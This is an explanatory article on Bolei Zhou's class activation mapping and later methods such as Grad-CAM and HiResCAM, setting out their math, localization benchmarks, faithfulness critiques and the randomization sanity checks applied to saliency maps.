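# Critiques of Bolei Zhou's Class Activation Mapping and Its Descendants as Explanations

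## How class activation mapping works and how well it locates objects

Class activation mapping (CAM) draws a heatmap over an image to mark the regions that contribute to an image classifier's score for a chosen class, such as "dog". *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method at MIT, where the first author, Bolei Zhou, was a doctoral student. Many later methods build on it, the best known being Grad-CAM. People use these maps both to find objects in pictures and to explain why a classifier gave its answer. The two uses are easy to confuse, and most criticism of CAM concerns its use as an explanation.

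### From class score to heatmap

A convolutional classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter (or channel) produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The grids in the last layers are coarse, often 14 by 14 cells, but they keep the rough layout of the image. Finally, the network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

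Well-known networks of the time, such as AlexNet and VGGnet, had several fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the class scores, and those layers lose the spatial layout. CAM requires a simpler ending, in which global average pooling replaces each feature map with the average of its values and one linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages.

Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$. The pooled value in the paper is $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$, which is a sum where the name promises an average. The two differ by a constant factor, the number of cells, so the choice only rescales the heatmap. The class score is then

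$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k = \sum_{x,y} \left[ \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \right].$$

The last step writes out $F_k$ and swaps the order of the two sums. The sum in brackets is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

Summing $M_c$ over all positions gives exactly $S_c$, because Zhou and his coauthors set the linear layer's bias term to zero.

Take a network with only two feature maps, each 2 by 2, and weights of 1 and 0.5 for the class in question:

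$$1 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pooled values are 4 and 2, so the score is 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is also the sum of the map's cells. Four fifths of the score comes from the top-left cell. Averaging instead of summing would divide the score and every number in the map by four.

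The familiar heatmap is the small grid stretched to the size of the input image and laid over it in color. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation produces the smooth contours in published heatmaps but adds no detail finer than the grid.

Each class has its own weights, and so its own map. Zhou and colleagues show this with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

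Networks without the simple ending that CAM needs must be modified and retrained, which can lower their accuracy. To apply CAM to VGGnet, the MIT group removed everything after the last convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, pooling and a linear layer, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. The share of images whose top guess was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The map also describes the rebuilt network rather than the original one it was meant to explain.

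### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that requirement. They wanted maps for networks as they stood, without retraining, including networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. Such networks have no single weight joining a feature map to an output, so Grad-CAM derives one from gradients. With $y^c$ for the class score, $A^k$ for feature map $k$ and $Z$ for the number of cells in it,

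$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right).$$

The derivative is the rate at which the class score changes as one cell of the feature map changes. Averaging it over all cells gives the map's weight, $\alpha_k^c$. Grad-CAM adds the weighted maps as CAM does, then applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU because they wanted features that raise the score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other classes too and located objects less well.

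In the two-map example, a small increase in any cell of the first map raises the score by the size of that increase, so the gradient is 1 in every cell. In the second map it is 0.5 everywhere. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient of each map as its weight, which gives the same weights as CAM, 1 and 0.5, and the same heatmap. On a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM therefore reproduces CAM up to scale, apart from the negative cells that the ReLU removes. If more nonlinear layers follow the feature maps, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences.

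### Two claims, and three ways for a map to be good

The 2015 paper claims that CAM can locate objects even though the network was trained without bounding boxes. It also claims that CAM can highlight "exactly which regions of an image are important for discrimination". These claims need different evidence, because the first is about where objects are in the image and the second is about which regions the network uses to classify it.

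Localization is how well a map covers the object that people have marked in the image. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used to reach its output; Selvaraju and colleagues define it as a visualization's ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". Plausibility is how right a map looks to a person. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize boats by the water around them. A map that highlighted the water would be faithful, but it would score badly on localization and look wrong to most viewers.

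The 2015 paper supports its claim about the network with the algebra above and example pictures. After showing that "dome" and "palace" produce different maps, Zhou and colleagues promise a quantitative demonstration, but they then measure box accuracy and classification accuracy. They come closest to testing the claim about the network in an experiment on 200 bird species. They drew a box from each heatmap, cropped the photograph to it, extracted features again and trained a new classifier on the crops. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.8%, so the boxes kept much of the information needed to tell the birds apart. But because the new classifier learned from the crops, this result does not show whether the original classifier relied on the same regions.

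In his talks, Zhou has presented CAM as an explanation all along. *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, an undated set of his slides that cites work from 2017, has the question "Why CNN makes the prediction?" above a picture that the network labels an Australian terrier with probability 0.75. Before introducing CAM, the slides cover his earlier work on single units, in which human annotators found that one channel responded to lamps and another to legs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a companion set by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, has CAM under the heading "Explaining the Output" and then explains outputs by the most active units, including a case where the network labeled a photograph of gardening "cutting vegetables". *Human-Centric AI for Computer Vision and Machine Autonomy*, a conference lecture by Zhou (2021), still has a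 chapter on CAM titled "Explaining the Prediction".

Zhou has also criticized heatmaps himself. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) write that a good explanation should be faithful to the network and simple enough to understand, and that heatmaps are "not informative enough to tell which concepts have been detected". Their method splits the CAM heatmap into one heatmap per named concept and gives the percentage each concept contributes to the score. For one image of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributes 21% and "palm" 7.6%, while 46% stays unexplained. They asked online workers which of two explanations for the same prediction was more reasonable, and the workers on average preferred the new one. This tests plausibility, although the abstract also reports more faithful explanations. Their criticism that heatmaps convey too little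 is separate from other critics' doubts about whether the maps are faithful to the network.

### How well the maps locate objects

The main evidence for the first claim comes from ILSVRC 2014, a contest on photographs from 1,000 classes. A system may make five guesses per image, each consisting of a class and a box. A guess is correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one well enough. The top-5 error is the share of images with no correct guess. To get a box from a heatmap, Zhou's group kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the tightest box around the largest connected patch.

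With this rule, a GoogLeNet rebuilt for CAM had a top-5 error of 42.9% on the test set, compared with 46.4% for an older method based on gradients at the pixels. The headline figure of 37.1% comes from allocating the five guesses differently, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. CAM became famous for the comparison between this figure and the 34.2% error of AlexNet, which was trained with boxes.

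The result is a real achievement for a network trained without boxes, but the comparison with AlexNet is flattering because AlexNet was the weaker architecture. GoogLeNet with full supervision had an error of 26.7%, and Zhou and colleagues concede that their method had a long way to go to match full supervision on the same architecture. They also adopted the five-box scheme because it improved results on the validation set, which comes with boxes, so some box labels did influence the method. Grad-CAM performs about equally well. On the validation set with VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM, with no loss of classification accuracy, had a top-5 localization error of 46.4% against CAM's 45.1%, and a top-1 error of 56.5% against 57.2%.

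CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Much of the later work tried to extend the map over the whole object, mostly by erasing parts of the image or of the feature maps during training. Published top-1 localization accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 49.4% to 62.3% in a few years.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, concluded that most of this progress was illusory. Researchers had chosen thresholds and other settings by looking at images with known boxes, sometimes the test images themselves, and each group had done so differently. A fixed threshold also favored methods that spread their scores more widely. Choe's team therefore tuned CAM and five successors on the same small set of labeled images, between 5 and 25 per class, with 30 random trials of settings for each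 method. They ran every method on three architectures and three datasets and scored each map at its best threshold, or across all thresholds where the dataset had pixel masks. They also supplied the true class so that classification errors would not affect the scores.

They added two baselines. The "few-shot" baseline trains a simple object finder directly on the labeled images that the other methods use only for tuning. The other baseline ignores the image and always puts a round blob in the middle. The table gives mean scores, in percent, over the three architectures. Hide-and-Seek, which blanks out random patches of the training images, did best of the five successors.

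| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Blob in the center | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

Four years of work had produced a gain of 0.2 points. A longer version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), uses a stricter box measure and evaluates each network at the end of training instead of at its best point. In that evaluation, all five successors score below CAM overall, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. These results cover only methods published up to about 2020.

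A centered blob that ignores the picture, shown in the bottom row of the table, scores within about 11 points of CAM on ImageNet because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The few-shot baseline overtakes CAM with one or two labeled images per class on birds and OpenImages, but needs eight to ten on ImageNet. CAM is still useful where there are no boxes at all.

Choe and colleagues think the task itself is the problem, and they give a short proof. Suppose we knew, for every patch of an image, the exact probability that the image belongs to the class "duck" given that patch. Photographs of ducks nearly always show water but seldom show the ducks' feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch of foot. If so, any threshold low enough to include the foot also includes the water. Even exact probabilities can therefore give a poor outline of the animal,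 which is one reason a localization score cannot replace a measure of faithfulness.

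## Where the maps match the network's computation and where they do not

In networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, a CAM heatmap splits the class score exactly among the cells of the last feature maps, apart from any bias term. Grad-CAM also covers other networks, where its heatmap may not split the score exactly. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) worked out when it does and proposed HiResCAM, which preserves the exact split in more networks than CAM can handle.

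### What averaging the gradients does

HiResCAM starts from the same gradients as Grad-CAM but does not average them. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell.

In a CAM architecture, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so it makes no difference that HiResCAM skips Grad-CAM's averaging step. At the last convolutional layer, both methods therefore reproduce CAM up to scale. This case is common because ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end this way. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on ImageNet photographs. The two methods had identical scores for overlap with the objects, and their scores on a test that removes the marked pixels differed by at most 0.0001.

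Now take away the pooling, so that the linear layer has a separate weight for every cell. With a single feature map $A$ and weights $w$ for the class,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the score is 3 × 2 = 6, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. The bottom-right cell is just as active, but its weight is zero. The gradients here are the weights themselves, and their average is 0.5. The two methods return

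$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{HiResCAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Grad-CAM gives the same heat to a cell that supplies the whole score and a cell that supplies none of it. It can also highlight evidence against the class. If the bottom-right weight were −1, that cell would lower the score by 3, but the average gradient would still be positive (0.25) and Grad-CAM would give both cells 0.75. Within one feature map, Grad-CAM can only keep the pattern of activations or flip the sign of every value in it.

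HiResCAM provably matches the network's computation when the last feature maps feed a single linear layer. The class score is then the sum of weight times activation over all cells, plus a bias. The gradient at each cell equals its weight, so HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient by activation, shows the terms of that sum added up at each position.

The proof does not extend to networks with several linear layers and ReLUs between them, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the current activations. Suppose the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the only activation and equals 3. The score is 1 and would fall to 0 if $a$ were 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both leave its cell in the map blank. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for such networks. They recommend CAM on a CAM architecture, or HiResCAM on a network with a single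 final linear layer, for sensitive uses.

To see how much the averaging matters on real photographs, they modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one linear layer without pooling. They then measured the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the true contributions on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by definition, since its map is the list of true contributions. They also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. The averaging therefore made these maps less faithful but more plausible. It can also make maps less plausible. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had predicted lung abnormalities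 from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

### Heat in a region that cannot affect the score

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct heatmap is known in advance. They removed the final pooling step from VGG-16, whose last feature maps feed three fully connected layers, and fixed the weights on the bottom nine of the maps' fourteen rows at zero. Convolutions mix neighboring pixels, so some pixels in the area covered by those nine rows still affect the score through the rows above. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, have no effect.

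The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for an otherwise identical network without the cut. Taimeskhanov and his coauthors say the drop was small because photographers usually center their subject.

They tested heatmaps on two sets of 100 images. Every image shows two animals of the same kind, one of them in the dead strip at the bottom. They made one set by splicing ImageNet photographs together, and the other by using the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal stacked on another. They then measured the norm of the heatmap within the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a map with equal heat everywhere would score about 49%, the square root of the strip's 24% share of the map.

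| Method | Source of the weights | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each feature map | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with each feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Loss of score after deleting each feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern of variation in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
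| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the norm squares the values, 22.7% corresponds to only about 5% of the squared heat, so most of Grad-CAM's heat was outside the strip. EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did about as badly as Grad-CAM, even though they use no gradients. All three err by giving each feature map a single weight, which puts heat in every cell where that map is active. HiResCAM's map is zero in the rows with severed links because the gradient there is exactly zero, although this network has too many linear layers for the proof to apply.

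The images are deliberately hard, because the strip always contains an animal that can activate the feature maps. Still, the best-known randomization tests, which Grad-CAM passed in 2018, do not check for this error.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer, in which the linear layer ignores the lower half of the image and the remaining weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is above zero wherever the image is not black, including in the ignored half. This is to be expected because a cell's value before the final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the average is positive. The theorem confirms that nothing in Grad-CAM forces the heat to zero in a region without influence. It covers only untrained weights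 and a single linear layer, so the case for trained networks rests on the experiment.

### From cells to pixels

Where CAM and HiResCAM are exact, they are exact about the cells of the last feature map. Overlaying the heatmap on the photograph requires stretching this grid to fit, which assumes that each cell represents the patch of image beneath it. But every convolution mixes in neighboring pixels, so after many layers a cell can depend on a much larger area than that patch.

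In the experiment with the severed rows, HiResCAM's stretched map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, though only 24% of the image had no effect on the score. Pixels in the remaining 37% could change the score through cells higher up, but HiResCAM could never mark them. A blank region on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored the pixels there.

Zhang and Günther tested the assumption more directly. They picked one cell of a 7-by-7 grid, altered the photograph in small steps to push the cell's activations toward zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. For a ResNet-101 and a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a local part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on broad areas of the body and background. In the shallowest of three face recognition networks, cells depended on pixels close to their own patches. In the two deeper ones, cells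 at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. These examples are enough to refute the assumption as a general rule. They don't show how wrong a typical heatmap is, because they include no measure of how far a cell's evidence usually lies from its patch.

Their repair, Feature Activation Map Explanation (FAME), applies the same procedure to the class score. It alters the image step by step to change the score, and the heatmap shows how much each pixel changed, after some blurring, which avoids stretching a coarse grid. In a test that removes the marked pixels and measures how much the network's performance drops, FAME scored 0.43 against Grad-CAM's 0.27 when 10% of the pixels were removed, though Grad-CAM was slightly ahead at 50%. FAME took nearly six times as long as Grad-CAM on pairs of face images. It also shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to, whereas CAM shows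 how the present score divides among regions.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces RefineCAM, a method for producing less coarse heatmaps. Earlier layers have finer feature maps, for example 56 by 56 cells, but their heatmaps are noisy. RefineCAM enlarges heatmaps from several layers to the size of the image and multiplies them, so a pixel stays hot only if it is hot in every heatmap.

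Multiplying the maps sharpens outlines but cannot restore a region that the original maps missed. If a deep cell draws its evidence from elsewhere in the image, multiplying will sharpen the map in the wrong place. The results also depend on the network. On the RefineCAM paper's own quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, the method raised the score of the variant Grad-CAM++ from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Both starting values come from the shallowest layer tested, where such heatmaps are noisiest.

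### The same probabilities with a different map

CAM has another weakness that no increase in resolution can cure. Take the linear layer of a CAM architecture and add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class, so that $w_k^c$ becomes $w_k^c + v_k$. Every class score rises by the same amount, $d = \sum_k v_k F_k$, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + d}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + d}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

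The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every possible image. Its heatmaps, however, are different:

$$M'_c(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + \sum_k v_k f_k(x,y).$$

The earlier example had two feature maps with weights 1 and 0.5, and its heatmap had a 4 in the top-left cell and a 1 in the bottom-right. Adding 2 to every class's weight for the second feature map changes the 1 to a 5, so the hottest spot moves to the bottom-right cell. Subtracting 1 from every class's weight for the first feature map changes the 4 to a 0.

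Oh and Noh (2025) give this derivation in *Beyond Softmax* and point out that a shift can also turn positive weights negative. CAM splits the class score correctly in all these networks, but the score can contain a part that does not affect the answer, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM explain the same score, so they have the same problem.

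A simple remedy predates Grad-CAM. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the explanation method DeepLIFT, recommends subtracting from each weight its mean over all classes. This removes any vector common to the classes, so all the equivalent networks produce the same map. In ordinary networks, the mean weight may already be close to zero. With the usual softmax loss, the updates to the weights of the different classes sum to zero at each step of plain gradient descent, so training leaves the mean weight where it began. The derivation proves that the probabilities do not determine the map, but it does not establish how much published heatmaps are distorted.

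To fix this, Oh and Noh copy the classifier's final layers and train the copy to give an independent yes-or-no answer for each class. Shifting every class's weights by the same amount would change the copy's answers, so training removes that ambiguity. But the heatmap then describes the copy, while the original layers still make the prediction. The gains were also uneven. One measure was the average loss of confidence when only the marked regions stayed visible, where a smaller loss is better. For CAM, it fell from 44% to 14% with a ResNet-50 on bird photographs but rose from 31% to 44% with a VGG-16 on car photographs.

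Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, went further and rebuilt the classifier so that the heatmap is part of its computation. In their model, CALM, one branch estimates how likely each cell is to hold the decisive cue, and another gives class probabilities for each cell. Multiplying the two gives $p(c, z \mid x)$, the probability that the image $x$ belongs to class $c$ and that the cue lies in cell $z$. The model's answer is the sum over cells,

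$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_z p(c, z \mid x),$$

so the map splits the probability instead of the score, and a shift common to all classes cannot alter it.

To test CALM, Kim and colleagues took 191 pairs of bird species that differ in one to three body parts. They subtracted one species' map from the other's and scored how well the difference matched those parts. CALM scored 34.3 out of 100 and CAM 29.6. The test assumes that the network tells the birds apart by the parts that human annotators listed. CALM also requires retraining the network, and accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet but rose slightly on the birds. Its maps still have to be enlarged to the size of the image, so the problem of matching cells to pixels remains.

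### Similar maps for different classes

Subtracting class B's CAM from class A's removes the shared vector without retraining and shows which regions favor A over B. *Finer-CAM* (2025) builds on this idea by explaining the difference between the target class and similar classes, with an adjustable weight on the comparison.

Maps for single classes often fail to show such differences. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two most likely classes. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half. Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201, it passed when computed at the last convolution but failed when computed at the normalization layer just before pooling.

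Near-identical maps for two classes can both be faithful. The two most likely classes may be two breeds of terrier, and the dog's head may well raise both scores. Even if each score were divided exactly among the regions of the image, both maps would then highlight the head. Such maps can be correct about each class without showing why the network chose one breed over the other.

CASE is a method designed to address that question. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes the component of the target's gradient that points in the direction of that average. It then uses the remaining gradient to weight the activations. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks.

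A CASE map no longer splits the class score among image locations. A shared weight shift can still change the map, because the amount CASE removes depends on the weights. When Williamson and colleagues deleted the 5% of pixels that each map scored highest, CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM at finding pixels that mattered to the network's confidence. On VGG-19, however, confidence fell less with CASE (0.132) than with Score-CAM (0.147) or LayerCAM (0.154), another CAM-type method. Williamson and colleagues suggest that evidence common to several classes can contribute a lot to the network's confidence, and CASE deliberately leaves that evidence out.

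## Randomization tests of saliency maps

Researchers found the errors described so far because they could work out the correct heatmap, or had cut the network's connections so that they knew part of it in advance. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for ordinary classifiers, where no correct heatmap is available. A map that stays the same when someone scrambles the network's weights cannot explain what the network learned, and one that stays the same when the network is trained on scrambled labels cannot explain how images relate to labels.

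Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of a trained network with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image and uses no classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. For a photograph of a bird, an edge detector draws the bird's outline, and a viewer who knows that the classifier answered "bird" may well mistake the outline for the reason behind that answer.

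### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps, then repeated this for each lower layer in turn until the whole network was randomized, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. In a separate run, they randomized one layer at a time, left the rest intact, and got similar results.

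For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained each small network until it classified more than 95% of the training images correctly. Such a network can only have memorized the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They did not run this test on ImageNet.

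"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, computed with and without the signs of the values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps window by window. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of gradients (HOGs), which record the direction of local edges. As a calibration, the paper also compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

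### Which methods passed

Plain gradients, which measure how fast the class score changes with each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. For example, randomizing all the weights of a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray left its guided backpropagation maps virtually indistinguishable from the originals.

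Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back from the class score to the pixels. At each ReLU, the ordinary procedure passes the signal on only where the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative signal:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0] \cdot R^{l+1}.$$

Here $R$ is the backward signal, $f^l$ is the activation in layer $l$, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps look cleaner than plain gradients. Theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, which Adebayo's team cites, suggests this may be because the procedure recovers part of the input image.

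A very small network shows how edges can appear in a saliency map even when the weights are random. It slides one random 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. The set of active units is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

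Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Suppose guided backpropagation gives 0.9 to a pixel on an edge and 0.1 to its neighbor. Grad-CAM is too coarse to separate the two and gives both 0.8, so the products are 0.72 and 0.08. If randomizing the network lowers Grad-CAM's value to 0.5, the products become 0.45 and 0.05, and the edge is still nine times as bright as its neighbor. Grad-CAM can dim or blank out a whole region, but the detail inside the region comes from guided backpropagation, which does not respond to the weights.

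The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the map keeps the signs of its values. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. On a digit with a black background, the background pixels equal the blank image, so the map is zero there whatever the gradients are, and the digit stays visible. As the weights became random, maps without signs remained similar, but the rank correlation of maps with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because pixels that had counted for the class now often counted against it. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input gave the same results.

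Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM but not Zhou's original CAM. This matters little for their Inception v3 results, because that network has a CAM architecture, on which the two methods give nearly the same map. Their small digit network has a fully connected layer after its convolutions, so its results do not carry over to CAM.

Grad-CAM's pass was not unanimous either. On SSIM with Inception v3, its maps stayed near the top of the scale, clustered with the two methods that failed. The formula suggests a reason. SSIM multiplies a term for the average brightness of two windows by a term for their pattern,

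$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the windows, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both windows are flat, the variances and the covariance vanish and the term equals 1. Adebayo's team used windows of 5 by 5 pixels, and a Grad-CAM map stretched from a coarse grid is nearly flat at that scale. SSIM may therefore rate two such maps as similar over much of the image even when their hot spots lie in different places.

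Other measures have the same weakness with smooth maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a weight test on the built-in heatmap of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. After full randomization, the hottest tenth of the patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the two maps was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure of the test.

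### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a randomization test because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and an untrained network may respond to it too. The two maps then match even if the method works correctly.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different features than an untrained one. In one task, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. They also combined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. Guided backpropagation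 gave visibly different maps for trained and untrained networks on all these tasks, and in the last two it highlighted the object relevant to the task.

So guided backpropagation's maps do depend at least partly on the network, although the 2018 results might suggest otherwise. The method still fails on ordinary photographs, which are what most people would use it on. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists largely of example maps judged by eye, and it covers only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so it does not affect the result for Grad-CAM. They conclude more broadly that a test both guided backpropagation and plain gradients can pass may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

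*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Masking tests hide the regions a map marks and measure how far the network's output falls. In masking tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the 30 highest-scoring patches of each replaced by blurred copies, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients. Plain gradients did better in the weight randomization test.

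They trace part of the discrepancy to noise. Two maps of pure noise have no covariance, so they get about the lowest similarity SSIM can give, which counts as the best result in a weight test. A method can therefore score better by being noisy. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which casts doubt on the plain gradient's good score. Noise is a smaller problem for Grad-CAM on Inception v3, where the gradients at the last convolution are the classifier's weights for the class.

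The other part concerns what randomization leaves in place. As long as only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still produce the same activations. The example with two feature maps from the first section shows this on a small scale. Its weights were 1 and 0.5. With random weights of −0.5 and 1 in their place, the CAM heatmap becomes

$$-0.5 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

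The hottest cell has moved from the top left to the bottom right, but the two empty cells stay empty for any choice of weights, so the old and new maps should be somewhat similar.

Binder and colleagues prove a more general version for a single unit with random weights. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. Strong activations thus tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomizing one layer of a ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, and a faithful map should hardly change in such a case.

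This is a good argument against expecting a map to change completely when half the network is intact. It does not answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no trained layer was left. Guided backpropagation may have done well in masking tests because the outlines and textures of objects matter to most classifiers, so a method that marks them will often mark pixels the network needs. An edge detector might do well for the same reason, but Binder's comparison did not include one.

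Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a pass-or-fail check but object to using its scores to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues had claimed little more for it. They held that a failure rules a method out for tasks that depend on the model or the labels, and hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A pass shows only that the weights make some difference to the map. Grad-CAM passed, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlighted parts of an image that could not affect the model's score.

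### How researchers use the tests in 2026

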